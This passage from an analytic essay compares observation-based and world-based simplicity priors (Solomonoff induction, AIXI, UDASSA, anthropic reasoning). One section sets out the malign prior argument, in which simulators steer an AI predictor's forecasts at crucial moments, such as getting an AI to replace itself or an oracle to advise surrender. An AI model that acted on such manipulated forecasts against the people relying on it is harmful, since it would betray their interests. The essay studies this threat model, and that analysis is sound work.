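Even a complex state doesn't guarantee agreement at every moment. Müller imagines a computer simulation of a simple world that contains an observer called Charlie, whose memories are rich enough to reveal the laws of that world. The person running the simulation then puts a giant pink rabbit next to Charlie's house. The simulated Charlie will probably soon show surprise. But the intervention doesn't change Charlie's current state, and under the postulate only that state affects what Charlie is likely to experience next. Charlie most likely continues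 in a world without the rabbit, and a different observer takes Charlie's place in the simulation.

Agreement can also break down if Bambi may die in Abby's world, since the postulate always gives her a next state.

These cases don't arise for a physicalist, whose hypotheses place Abby and Bambi in a shared world, each with her own locating map. The probability that Bambi sees the sunrise is the total weight of the worlds in which her map yields a sunrise. If Abby perceives Bambi correctly, those are also the worlds in which Abby sees Bambi see it. Müller accepts that this agreement is "a triviality" for a physicalist. It holds however young Bambi is. Abby and Bambi may still give the sunrise different probabilities if one knows more than the other, but they are uncertain about the same event.

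### How much of the equivalence this supports

Müller's results fit well with the equivalence thesis for a reasoner's own observations. As Müller notes, if physics gives computable probabilities for what a video camera in Times Square will record, Solomonoff forecasts of the recording converge to those probabilities. This follows from the older convergence theorem, which doesn't depend on his postulate. Under his own theorem, observers could also find themselves in an apparently lawful world even if no physical world were producing their observations. The success of physics is therefore weak evidence against starting from a phenomenalist prior.

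The equivalence thesis is about two reasoners with the same history who forecast the same string. The sunrise case isn't a counterexample, because it compares the chances for Bambi's string with what Abby's world implies about Bambi. Everything Abby will learn about Bambi arrives in Abby's own string, and for that string the two kinds of prior stay within a constant factor of each other. The rabbit doesn't separate the two priors either, because a physicalist with Charlie's memories would have no more reason to expect a rabbit than a phenomenalist would. Neither has any evidence that someone is about to interfere.

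A prior over one observer's string does not give a joint probability for two observers. Suppose two cameras face a lamp that is on half the time at random. A physicalist who knows this gives a probability of 1/2 to both cameras recording light at a given moment. A phenomenalist can give a probability of 1/2 to light in each camera's string, taken separately. But the joint probability could then be 1/2, if both cameras see the same lamp, or 1/4, if each sees its own independent lamp.

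The phenomenalist can try to fill this gap by applying a second locating map to the programs behind M. But programs that predict the first camera's output equally well may contain different second cameras, or none. As with the die in the closed box, we may never be able to tell them apart by observation.

The phenomenalist can also forecast with M without accepting Müller's postulate, and then use the programs behind M to determine what Bambi sees, just as a physicalist would. Accepting the postulate makes a difference to an agent that cares about Bambi. Müller points out that hugging the Bambi in one's own world can be expected to make the real Bambi happy only if the two sets of chances agree. So an agent that wants Bambi to be happy, and not just to see her look happy, needs to know more than what it will observe itself.

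## Do the two priors disagree while evidence is limited?

Two reasoners whose priors stay within a constant factor of each other can still disagree completely about something neither has tested. Suppose hypotheses A and B give identical forecasts for everything a reasoner has seen, and differ only on whether the room behind an unopened door is dark (A) or lit (B). If A's program is 500 bits shorter, the Solomonoff prior gives A 2^500 times as much weight as B, or about 3 × 10^150 times. Observations that both hypotheses predict equally well don't change those odds, however many there are.

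Now suppose the lengths are reversed for a physicalist, so that B is 500 bits shorter. The phenomenalist is almost certain that the room is dark, and the physicalist is almost certain that it is lit. If no other hypotheses matter, each prior still gives every sequence at least 2^−500 of the weight that the other gives it, which is enough to make them equivalent up to a constant. The reasoners will keep disagreeing for as long as the door stays shut. When they open it, one of them loses about 500 bits, and they agree from then on. Averaged over a million observations, that loss is only 0.0005 bits per observation.

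The constants determine how much two particular priors can differ. Kosoy and Appel, who proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, argue that the actual differences are large enough to make a phenomenalist reason badly. Their objections are to Cartesian agents such as AIXI.

### The cost of the locating map

A preference for short programs makes sense if the world follows simple laws, but Kosoy and Appel think the locating map probably takes more bits than the laws do. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that physicists describe quantum fields, and that translating those into what an eye sees when a head turns two degrees is extremely complicated. Hutter's estimate of 111 bits for locating one person doesn't contradict this, because it leaves out perception, which Kosoy and Appel consider the part that takes many bits. Nobody has written out such a map, so both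 sides are guessing at its length.

A defender of Solomonoff induction can reply that having to learn even a long map adds little to a reasoner's total prediction loss. If the map takes 1,000 bits, a reasoner that has to learn it loses at most about 1,000 bits more, over its whole existence, than one that starts with it. A camera recording one bit per second produces that many in 17 minutes. The map's length also doesn't change the relative probability of two worlds that need the same map. So the length alone shows only that the reasoner learns more slowly, by a limited amount.

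The simplest physicalist prior has the same penalty, because it also counts the length of the map. To avoid it, a physicalist needs another way of choosing maps. In the approach Kosoy described to Filan, the agent knows its own program. Given a possible world, it searches for places where that program is running and expects to see the inputs the program receives there. The agent runs the same search in every world, so no world gains an advantage from having a shorter map.

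Kosoy and Appel also argue that learning time can grow much faster than description length. In their example, an agent must enter an n-digit password to get a reward, and can try again after each failure. A six-digit password takes about 20 bits to specify, but there are a million possible passwords, so an agent that tries them one by one needs about 500,000 attempts on average.

This doesn't contradict the bounds on prediction. An agent that considers every code equally likely expects each attempt to fail and is nearly always right. Its total log loss by the time it succeeds is about 20 bits, however long that takes. The example shows that an agent can be slow to learn what to do, and a physicalist at the same keypad would be just as slow. It would be a problem for phenomenalists in particular if they had to discover the locating map by guessing, since each extra bit could then double the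 number of guesses. But an agent can learn a lot about its camera by watching what the camera records.

Another objection concerns what an agent expects before it has seen anything. Specifying a map that reads bits from a robot's camera may take about as much information as specifying one that reads them from a random clump of dust in space, so a Cartesian agent starts out thinking it is about equally likely to be the robot or the dust. A physicalist agent that searches for its own program would not consider the dust, because the program isn't running there.

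This is a difference in prediction, but evidence soon removes most of it. If the dust produces random bits, every orderly bit the agent receives cuts the dust hypothesis's weight roughly in half relative to a hypothesis that predicted the bit. Kosoy and Appel accept that Solomonoff induction quickly discards such hypotheses. They worry more about the remaining ones, which all fit the past well and may take a long time to tell apart.

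### The towel and the theory of evolution

Suppose someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, and every pixel goes black for the first time. Kosoy and Appel point out that this event is simple to describe in terms of pixels but very complicated in terms of physics. A Cartesian agent can therefore add an exception to its hypothesis with little extra complexity, so that ordinary physics holds until all the pixels are black and then the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces, changes. In physical terms, it would be absurd for the laws of nature to depend on one camera.

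Suppose the exception adds 20 bits to a program that predicts the camera's inputs. The phenomenalist then gives the hypothesis with the exception about one millionth of the weight of ordinary physics. If a world program has to identify this camera among all physical objects before it can change the laws, the exception might add 1,000 bits, and the relative weight would be about 10^−301. Both hypotheses fit past observations equally well, because the pixels have never all been black.

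In this case the two priors predict different things, though the difference is small if the exception takes 20 bits to specify. A defender can add that the exception is ruled out as soon as someone removes the towel and the room looks normal. But there are many possible exceptions, and their weights add up. Even an unlikely exception could affect a decision if the agent expects something terrible to follow from a black screen.

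A physicalist avoids the problem only by restricting its locating maps, as the search for the agent's own program does. With the simplest induced prior, the exception can go into the map instead of the laws. The map copies the camera's pixels until they are all black, then reads from somewhere else. This again takes only about 20 bits.

The last objection concerns theories of the agent's origin. The theory of evolution helps to explain why people exist, and Kosoy and Appel count this as evidence for it. People can also use it to make useful predictions, for example that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it has no need to explain why it exists. Kosoy told Filan that events before the agent existed are not defined in the Cartesian framework.

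That goes too far if it means that a phenomenalist cannot learn about evolution. The theory can gain weight by predicting the fossils, genes and bacteria that the agent observes, and a program that simulates a universe may simulate its past too. A universe in which nothing like the agent ever arises also gains no weight from a map that searches for the agent, because it contains no observations for the map to extract. The phenomenalist may still lack a separate reason to favor theories under which its existence was likely. How much a physicalist gains from such a reason depends on how it counts observers. The objection alone does not show that the phenomenalist forecasts differently or learns more slowly.

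### Simulations with cheap maps

The most serious objection about locating maps is the malign prior argument, which Christiano put forward in 2016. Xu sets it out at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), and the worry about aliens that Matolcsi and a commenter discussed is based on it. Some very short programs produce rich universes. For example, the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules, can produce very complicated behavior. Intelligent beings may evolve in some of these universes and simulate the data that a Solomonoff predictor elsewhere receives, to influence its user's decisions.

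The argument then works as follows:

1. The simulators copy the predictor's observations into a part of their universe that is easy to locate, such as their equivalent of the spins of electrons.
2. A map that reads those spins may be much shorter than one that reads the pixels of a camera on Earth. If the whole hypothesis is 100 bits shorter as a result, it gets 2^100 times as much weight as the true one.
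3. The simulators reproduce the true observations exactly, so the evidence never reduces this advantage.
4. Just before an important decision, they choose what the simulated predictor will see next. Since their hypothesis has nearly all the weight, the real predictor expects the same thing.

If the forecast is wrong, the simulation hypothesis is eventually ruled out, but by then the damage may be permanent. In Kosoy's example, the simulators make it seem that something wonderful will happen if an AI replaces itself with a different AI, and something horrible will happen if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself, and only then sees that the forecast was false.

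The bounds on prediction error allow a false forecast at a crucial moment, because it adds only a finite number of bits to the total error. In a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a commenter argues that with enough data the simulators must lose their influence, since they can keep it only by predicting correctly. But nobody can calculate how much data is enough. The bounds also apply only to computable worlds, and a computable world can't contain a true Solomonoff predictor or respond to what one predicts. They don't cover an agent like AIXI, because its future inputs depend on its own actions.

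*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the simulators also live inside computable programs, so they can't compute the Solomonoff prior or exactly simulate anyone who uses it. Kosoy answers that the argument needs only an agent that prefers simple explanations, states its hypotheses in terms of its own inputs, and reasons well enough to estimate what simulators would want. The agent doesn't have to use Solomonoff induction in particular. It would only have to estimate what kinds of beings are common, not simulate another universe in detail.

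Wyeth (2025) partly changes his position in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. He used to think that if Solomonoff induction assigns substantial probability to a simulation, then people should too, so there is no attack. He now accepts that the prior is mistaken in giving no special weight to the hypothesis that a computer is running the predictor. Under this prior, evidence that the predictor is in a robot would be unexpected, and a simulation would explain it.

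It is much less clear whether the simulators have shorter programs. Wyeth quotes Dai's comparison of a real planet with copies of it in another universe with the same laws of physics. The program for either the planet or a copy needs those laws, the starting conditions of its universe and a pointer to it. If the programs are about the same length, a trillion copies together outweigh the original by a trillion to one.

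The simulators may also save bits by copying only places where someone is making important decisions, while an ordinary locating map has to pick these out from all the stars and dust. But their universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have a lot of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about other universes. Wyeth also notes that only a few moments have short descriptions. A predictor that passes many of these moments without interference gathers evidence that nobody is interfering, although this could take many years. He doesn't find the argument obviously wrong, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

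If the argument works, the simplest physicalist prior is no safer, since it also favors short maps. Searching for the agent's own program removes the advantage of an easily located copy. Kosoy conjectures, but hasn't proved, that physicalists in the same universe with the same prior and evidence would reach the same conclusions, whereas a Cartesian AI might conclude that it is in a simulation while the people around it have no reason to.

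Even that search may not be enough, because a simulation also runs the agent's program. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, makes the case without relying on program lengths. He imagines people asking an honest oracle whether to fight a neighboring alien civilization or accept its demands. The oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because simulations take little compute and there may be millions of them for every real decision like this. It also thinks the simulators probably share the aliens' values and will reward surrender. It therefore forecasts that people will be happier with the result if they surrender, even though in the real world they would have won the war.

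A physicalist that divides its probability evenly among all running copies of its program would reason the same way. The argument from the number of copies affects both kinds of reasoner, while the argument from short maps affects only those that favor short maps. A phenomenalist and a physicalist could therefore make very different forecasts at a crucial moment only if the physicalist has also found a safe way to weight copies.

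A Cartesian agent might also learn to reason like a physicalist. Kosoy suggests in her review of Xu's post that one of the agent's hypotheses could be a physicalist reasoner that predicts the agent's inputs. AIXI has trouble with this because the hypothesis would have to include a program for AIXI, and AIXI is uncomputable, so no finite program can implement it. An agent with a finite program avoids this problem, but the reasoner inside the hypothesis must take less computation to run than the whole agent, and Kosoy warns that it might have goals of its own.

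### Simple distributions instead of simple strings

Matolcsi has also proposed a change to the Solomonoff prior that removes a different penalty for location. He starts from a common informal version, in which each program prints one fixed stream of observations and longer programs get less weight. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, he makes the weight of an n-bit program fall slightly faster than 2^−n, so that the weights have a finite sum. All programs of N bits or more then together get only about 1/N of the total weight.

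This has a strange consequence for quantum physics. Suppose that all the quantum outcomes a person has observed look random and would together take a million bits to list. All histories that need at least that many bits share only about a millionth of the prior, so the person should suspect that some short program generates the outcomes and that they only look random. Similarly, if physicists found a constant of nature with no apparent formula, under this version they should be nearly certain that a simple formula exists.

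Matolcsi's remedy is to give weight to simple probability distributions and treat the observations as a sample from one of them. A very short program can specify the distribution for fair coin tosses. Almost all long sequences drawn from it lack a short description of their own, but together these sequences keep a fixed share of the prior at any length. A random-looking history is then unsurprising, and so is a constant drawn at random from some range. A person can also be at an ordinary place in the universe without that place needing an unusually short description.

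However, the standard Solomonoff prior already does this. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that feeding random bits to a universal computer, as M does, gives exactly the same class of priors as taking a mixture, with computable weights, of all distributions (strictly, semimeasures) that a program can approximate from below. Matolcsi acknowledges in the comments on his post that his version may be the usual one in academic work. The proposal therefore corrects an informal account of Solomonoff induction and leaves M unchanged. It also does not separate phenomenalists from physicalists, since the induced prior allows for chance in the same way.

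It also doesn't remove the problem of simulations or the problem of choosing a computer to measure program length on. Matolcsi thinks both problems affect every formal prior he can think of.

### The choice of universal computer

Suppose someone claims there is a 50 percent chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. Matolcsi points out that on some universal computer, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door right now" is a very short program, because Bigfoot is built into the programming language. More evidence would eventually correct the resulting prior, but a person deciding whether to open the door has to rely on the evidence available now.

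For any two computers chosen in advance, there is a fixed limit on how much their priors can differ in total. There is no such limit if we start with a particular sequence and then choose the computers. Sterkenburg notes that the ratio between the two probabilities for that sequence "can be literally anything". A reasoner's past is one particular sequence, so without a reason to prefer some computers over others, the theory puts no limit on how much two priors can disagree about what comes next.

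The simplest physicalist prior is a Solomonoff prior on a different computer, so its disagreements with M are the kind that arise between any two Solomonoff priors on different computers. Two phenomenalists who use different computers may disagree with each other more than either does with a physicalist. So if a phenomenalist and a physicalist make different early forecasts, it may not be because one starts with observations and the other with worlds.

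The problem gets worse for reasoners that someone could build. Nobody can compute a Solomonoff prior, so a real reasoner must use a computable approximation, and every computable predictor fails badly on some simple sequence. In one such sequence, each bit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 if the probabilities are equal. The sequence is computable because a program can generate it by running the predictor, but the predictor has a log loss of at least one bit at every step.

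Another computable predictor may forecast that sequence perfectly. An approximation of M and an approximation of the induced prior therefore need not stay within any constant factor of each other, and their forecasts need not converge. As Sterkenburg reports, Neth concludes that defenders of Solomonoff induction can answer the problem of choosing a computer by appealing to convergence, or the problem of uncomputability by appealing to approximations, but they can't do both.

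The weakest form of the equivalence thesis still holds. If a physicalist's prior is computable, a phenomenalist can calculate its forecasts and adopt them exactly. But two reasoners who each approximate their own simplicity prior are no longer guaranteed to end up agreeing.

### Priors that an agent never tests

A predictor that only observes will see evidence against a bad forecast if it arises, but an agent that chooses its own actions can avoid that evidence forever. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that this can happen to AIXI, which learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not generally the results of actions it doesn't take.

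They construct a "dogmatic prior" from any rule of behavior that a program can follow, such as "never leave the room", and any ordinary universal prior for an agent like AIXI. They define an environment called hell, which behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent obeys the rule. If the agent breaks the rule, it gets zero reward from then on. The dogmatic prior gives hell a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the ordinary prior by a small number, ε/2.

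Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01:

1. While the agent obeys, hell and the ordinary prior give the same probability to everything it sees. Its probability of being in hell therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99 percent, however long it lives.
2. If it breaks the rule, it can expect an average reward of at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, even if the ordinary environment would then give it the highest possible reward.
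3. So as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01 from obeying, it obeys.

The new prior is also universal, since it gives every history at least 1/200 of the weight that the ordinary prior gives it. A factor of 200 is less than 8 bits, which would hardly matter to a predictor, but it can keep an agent in one room for its whole life. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any computable rule of behavior, some universal prior makes AIXI do almost exactly as well as that rule in every environment.

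Leike and Hutter give a second example for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps. They change the universal computer so that it reads a random bit for each of those steps and uses it to scramble the agent's action. The agent's actions then make no difference to the rewards it expects, so it has no reason to choose one over another. They admit this computer is unnatural, because even its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps. But the two examples show that no theorem can guarantee that AIXI will behave well whichever universal computer it uses.

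This limits how much the equivalence proof implies about agents. Two agents could want the same rewards, have priors within a small constant factor of each other and make the same forecasts about everything they see, yet behave differently forever. They would differ only in what they expected from actions that one of them never took. That is still a difference in prediction, even though neither agent's observations reveal it. A phenomenalist can remove the difference by copying the physicalist's forecasts for every possible action, but having a prior within a constant factor of the physicalist's is not enough.

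Leike and Hutter designed their priors to cause trouble, and the equivalence proof gives no reason to think an ordinary switch from M to an induced prior would have such an effect. But some of the earlier cases come close to it. An agent that gave enough weight to disaster after a black screen would never cover its camera, so it would never find out that no disaster follows. In his conversation with Kosoy, Filan raises a version of the malign prior argument that works the same way. The simulators threaten something terrible if the agent ever departs from their instructions, so it never discovers that the threat was empty.

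One remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent with the dogmatic prior would sometimes pick the ordinary hypothesis, leave the room and learn that it had been wrong about hell, though exploring is risky because the agent would never get another reward if it had been right.

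## What should an agent expect when there is more than one of it?

If a world contains several observers with the same past, a reasoner can know everything about that world and still be unable to predict what it will see. In World 2 of the two-world example, which has a probability of 1/3, both observers see red first, and then one sees red again and the other sees green. The prior over worlds does not determine which observer the reasoner would be. If it is sure it would be the one who sees red again, it gives green a probability of zero, and if it is sure it would be the other, it gives green 1/3. The earlier answer of 1/6 came from the extra assumption that World 2's probability is split evenly between the two observers.

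The reasoner might also multiply each world's probability by its number of observers, since World 2 has two and World 1 has only one. This gives 2/3 × 1 for World 1 and 1/3 × 2 for World 2. These are equal, so after rescaling each world has a probability of 1/2, and each observer in World 2 has a probability of 1/4. The probability of green after red therefore rises from 1/6 to 1/4.

| World | Observer | Sees | Even split within each world | Worlds weighted by observers |
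|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the only one | red, red | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | the first | red, red | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 2 | the second | red, green | 1/6 | 1/4 |

Computer programs may face this problem before people do, since anyone who can run a program can run it twice. In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, Jones and Müller (2024) estimate that a computer simulating a human mind would slow down by a factor of not much more than 100 if it ran about ten copies in parallel.

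### Self-sampling and self-indication

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two standard rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, a reasoner treats itself as a random pick from the observers that actually exist, or from a group of them called its reference class. In the two-world example everyone sees red first, so the first light doesn't change the odds between the worlds, and the probability of green is 1/6. Under the self-indication assumption, a reasoner treats its own existence as evidence for worlds with many observers in its situation. It multiplies each world's probability by the number of observers who share its evidence, which makes the probability of green 1/4.

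Self-sampling can give different answers for different reference classes. Suppose World 1 also contains someone who sees a blue light first. If the reference class includes this person, only half of World 1's observers see red first, so seeing red cuts World 1's weight from 2/3 to 1/3. The two worlds are then equally likely, and the probability of green is 1/4. If the class includes only people who see red first, the probability is still 1/6. Self-indication gives 1/4 in both cases, because people with different evidence don't affect the calculation.

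Bostrom objects to self-indication with the story of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed their theories of the universe down to two, which are equally plausible. In the first, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and in the second, a trillion times as many. Before they run an experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them not to bother, because by self-indication the second is already a trillion times as likely as the first. If they run it anyway and the result favors the first theory by a million to one, the philosopher will still favor the second by a million to one.

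Defenders of self-indication can accept this, but they also have a technical problem. Suppose there are infinitely many possible worlds, and the nth has probability 2^−n and contains 4^n observers. Self-indication multiplies the two numbers, which gives 2^n. This grows without limit, so no rescaling can turn the results into probabilities. Physicalists who weight worlds by program length can't easily rule this out, because some very short programs run for a very long time and could produce enormous numbers of observers.

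### How UDASSA treats copies

UDASSA ("universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption") is a way to weight observers that also works in infinite worlds. Hal Finney explains both parts in *Summary of UDASSA*. The universal distribution is a version of the Solomonoff prior. Under the self-selection assumption, a reasoner should treat its present observer-moment as a random pick from all observer-moments, weighted by the universal distribution. An observer-moment is a stretch of experience too short to contain any noticeable change.

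In Christiano's version, a universe U and a pointer x together describe an experience. If a machine makes a perfect copy of someone, the descriptions (U, x1) and (U, x2) are about equally long, so the two copies get nearly equal weight, and together they get about twice the weight of an uncopied person. If World 2 takes one more bit to specify than World 1, and each observer takes the same number of bits to locate, this weighting gives green a probability of 1/4, as self-indication does.

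Christiano also applied UDASSA to a simulated person. Suppose the computer running the simulation is two atoms thick, and someone splits it into two working computers, each one atom thick. If this doubled the person's weight, the doubling would have to happen at a particular moment. Christiano saw no good way to choose that moment, since the layers might run independently before they separate or stay synchronized afterwards. Under UDASSA, the thick computer counts double from the start because each layer has its own description pointing to it, so splitting the computer doesn't change the person's weight.

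Dai, who has since rejected UDASSA, found this result hard to accept. Suppose the person must choose between moving to a computer half as thick and tossing a coin that ends the simulation if it lands tails. Both options halve the person's expected weight, so UDASSA treats them as equally bad, although the person wouldn't notice the move. Another reader replied that the result depends on how x works. If x finds the computer once and then tracks it over time, making the computer thinner requires almost no extra bits. Only splitting the computer divides the weight, because x must then record which half to follow.

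If an infinite universe contains infinitely many copies of a person, they can't all get equal weight, because any positive weight would add up to infinity and a weight of zero would add up to zero. UDASSA avoids this because most places in an infinite universe have very long descriptions. If each location description x marks its own end, the weights of all possible x's add up to at most one, so all the observers in a universe together get no more than the universe's own weight. This also limits how strongly the presumptuous philosopher can favor universes with more observers, because once the short descriptions are taken, additional observers add very little weight.

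The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that this makes some people more probable than others for no good reason. He imagines identical people in numbered white rooms and a map in which each person is located by their room number, written in binary. In his code, each extra digit divides a person's weight by three. Room 1 takes one digit and room 10 takes four (1010), so a person who doesn't know their room number should think they are 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10.

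Carlsmith turns this into a bet. Someone wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, each time with no memory of the other waking and no concern for it. Room 2 takes one more digit to specify, so the probabilities are 75 percent for room 1 and 25 percent for room 2. A bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2 then looks worth $5 on average. But someone who accepts it both times always loses $40 in total.

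Nobody thinks that room numbers would determine the shortest map, but Carlsmith's larger complaint is that nobody knows what would determine it. A map could use chance bits to pick an observer at random from each world, in which case World 2's observers would share its weight and the probability of green would return to 1/6. A map that picked from computers instead of atoms would give thicker computers no extra weight. A quark is also much easier to describe in the language of physics than a human observer, so it's unclear why anyone should have expected to be a human. He concludes that applying UDASSA to particular cases is mostly guesswork.

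Defenders of UDASSA point out that it gives some weight to every computable locating rule, so a reasoner that starts with a bad one can learn from its mistakes. Carlsmith replies that anyone can spread their confidence over several rules without adopting UDASSA. His reply seems right, so this advantage isn't unique to either kind of prior.

### Copying the copy

Dai's main objection is that someone about to be copied can't use UDASSA to work out what to expect afterwards, because it weights observer-moments without linking them into lives. Suppose a machine copies a person at time 0 and then copies the copy at time 1. At time 2, three people remember walking up to the machine. Before the first copying, what probability should the person give to being the original at time 2?

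Following the process step by step gives a 1/2 chance of being the original. The first copying splits the person's future into two equal parts, and the second splits only the copy's part, leaving 1/4 for each of the two resulting people. Counting the three people at time 2 equally gives the original 1/3.

Both answers have a counterintuitive consequence. If the answer is 1/3, the person's chance of being the original falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because a machine copies someone else, perhaps on another continent. If the answer is 1/2, three people with the same memories have unequal probabilities, which depend on the order of events. If the machine had made both copies at once, each of the three would presumably have had a probability of 1/3.

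UDASSA gives the three observer-moments at time 2 about equal weight because their descriptions are about equally long. These weights only compare the observer-moments with one another, and don't give the probability that the person at time 0 will turn into one of them. In the pure form of the view, Dai says, nobody "remains" themselves or "becomes" a copy, and people should make choices by weighing all observer-moments directly.

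The Solomonoff prior M does link moments, because it is a distribution over whole sequences. Once the three people start to see different things, M assigns a probability to each way the record could continue. Those probabilities depend on which programs are short. One program might follow one body forward and use a chance bit each time the body splits, which gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Another might pick one of the three bodies at time 2 and read back its memories, which gives 1/3 each. M includes both programs, and so does the simplest physicalist prior, since each program is a universe with a locating map.

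### The xerographic distribution

Cosmologists have the same problem even without copying machines, because in a large enough universe, everything humanity has ever recorded or remembered probably exists in more than one place by chance. In *The Xerographic Distribution*, Srednicki and Hartle (2010) show how this affects prediction in a simple case. They assume a finite universe, classical physics, and a theory T that determines everything that happens.

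If a theory T implies exactly one instance of humanity's data, it also predicts what we will see next. If there are several instances with different futures, T still predicts the future of each one, and an observer outside the universe could check these predictions. But T doesn't determine which instance is ours, so it doesn't predict what we will see. Srednicki and Hartle therefore assign each instance a probability of being ours, and call these probabilities the xerographic distribution. People inside the universe can then test only the combined predictions of T and this distribution. Quantum mechanics doesn't supply the distribution, because its probabilities describe what happens at each place, not which place is ours.

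This is a locating map with probabilities, stated as a separate premise. Srednicki and Hartle see no reason why the obvious choice, a probability of 1/N for each of N copies, must be right. In their earlier paper, *Science in a Very Large Universe* (2009), they argue that scientists should test rival distributions just as they test rival theories, and shouldn't assign probability one to any distribution or theory.

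Before this, Hartle and Srednicki had tried to do without any such distribution. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) restates their model. A universe goes through N cycles, each either red or blue, and in each cycle observers exist with probability p. In one theory all the cycles are red, and in the other only M of them are. Hartle and Srednicki took the probability of "we exist and observe red" to be the probability that at least one red cycle contains observers:

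1 − (1 − p)^(number of red cycles).

Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, p is 1/2, and the second theory has only 10 red cycles. The formula then gives 0.999 for the second theory and practically 1 for the first, so seeing red is almost no evidence for either. If observers instead treat themselves as randomly chosen from all observers, they have a 1 percent chance of seeing red under the second theory, so seeing red favors the first by 100 to 1.

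In *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007), Bousso, Freivogel and Yang objected that the formula would make experimental science impossible. Suppose a result has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any single laboratory if a theory is true. If the universe contains ten million such laboratories, the chance that at least one gets this result is 99.995 percent. Under the formula, physicists who saw it would have no reason to doubt the theory, and since they don't know how many laboratories there are, they could not draw conclusions from any experiment. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang think the success of science supports treating our own laboratory as typical.

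The formula also can't forecast what one observer will see next. In the two-world example, the probability that someone sees a second red light is 1, because this happens in both worlds, and the probability that someone sees green is 1/3. These add up to 4/3, because both happen in World 2, but the probabilities of what one observer will see next can't add up to more than 1.

Evidence can test a xerographic distribution only together with a theory. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) points out that different assumptions about how typical we are can lead to the same prediction. For example, a physicalist who gives each of the two worlds a probability of 1/2, and splits World 2 into 2/3 for the first observer and 1/3 for the second, also gives green 1/6. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) reports that in one kind of multiverse model, with the theory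 held fixed, the even distribution gives the observed data the highest probability, which favors typicality. But this result is relative to a particular reference class, which still has to be chosen.

### Restriction A

Jones and Müller generalize the point beyond cosmology. They say a physical theory has Restriction A if, for some experiments, it gives no joint probability distribution for what all the agents will observe. If there is only one agent in such an experiment, the theory doesn't predict what that agent will see.

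In their simplest example, a machine duplicates a woman called Freya. One copy wakes up in a blue room and the other in a green room. The machine later erases both copies' memories of the rooms and merges the copies into one person. Classical physics can describe every step, but it doesn't give a probability that Freya will see green. Any number from 0 to 1 is consistent with everything an outside observer could measure.

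Müller notes that people who wonder where they are can usually ask instead where a particular body is, such as that of the patient with a certain ID number. Freya can't do this before the experiment, because both bodies will have an equal claim to be hers, so the puzzle isn't just about the word "I".

Repeating the experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a physicist goes through the machine ten times, and nobody merges the copies or erases their memories. There are then 1,024 physicists, of whom 252 have seen green exactly five times and one has seen it ten times. Most of them will conclude that the probability of green is near 1/2. But we can trust the majority only if we already assume that each copy counts equally.

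The philosopher Adam Elga argues for that assumption using an unrelated coin toss. Suppose an agent gives probability e to being the original and 1 − e to being the duplicate. Someone tosses a fair coin and tells the agent that either it landed heads and the agent is the original, or it landed tails and the agent is the duplicate. These possibilities had probabilities e/2 and (1 − e)/2, so the probability of heads is now e. Elga holds that the agent has learned nothing about the coin, so the probability of heads must still be 1/2, and e must be 1/2 too. An agent that already thought it was probably the original would reject this premise and treat the message as evidence for heads.

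Jones and Müller show that equal weighting leads to something like self-indication if one adds a second assumption, that learning which copy one is shouldn't change one's forecast when every copy is about to go through the same procedure. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a random process has several outcomes. Outcome i has probability p_i, and if it happens, a machine turns Freya into m_i copies.
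2. Imagine first splitting Freya into a very large number N of copies, each of whom goes through this process in a separate laboratory. About N × p_i laboratories get outcome i, and they contain about N × p_i × m_i Freyas.
3. If all these Freyas count equally, the probability of finding oneself with outcome i is proportional to p_i × m_i.
4. Now tell each of the N Freyas, before the process starts, which laboratory she is in. By the second assumption, her forecast stays the same, although she now faces only a single run. So the rule also holds for one Freya and one laboratory.

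With probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and one or two copies, this rule gives the 1/4 in the two-world example.

The rule also makes people in the same room disagree. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin while Freya and a colleague, Wigner, are asleep in a laboratory. If it lands heads, a machine turns Freya into 1,000 copies. It never copies Wigner. Under the rule, Freya should give tails a probability of 1/1,001, while Wigner should give it 1/2. They have the same information about the experiment and are forecasting the same coin, but no joint distribution is consistent with both forecasts.

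A physicalist can avoid this by keeping the probability of heads at 1/2 and dividing it among Freya's copies, as self-sampling does. But with many laboratories, about half the coins land heads, so nearly all the Freyas are in laboratories with heads, and self-sampling again gives tails a probability of about 1/1,001. Freya's forecast for her own coin would therefore depend on whether the other laboratories exist.

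In the sunrise example, Abby and Bambi automatically agreed if they were physicalists, because they shared a world. Freya and Wigner also share a world, but they agree only if they use the right locating rule. For a single agent, Müller sees Restriction A as a gap that physics should fill, and he tries to fill it with his postulate about observer states. For several agents, he accepts the restriction because he doesn't think they must share a world.

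### Boltzmann brains

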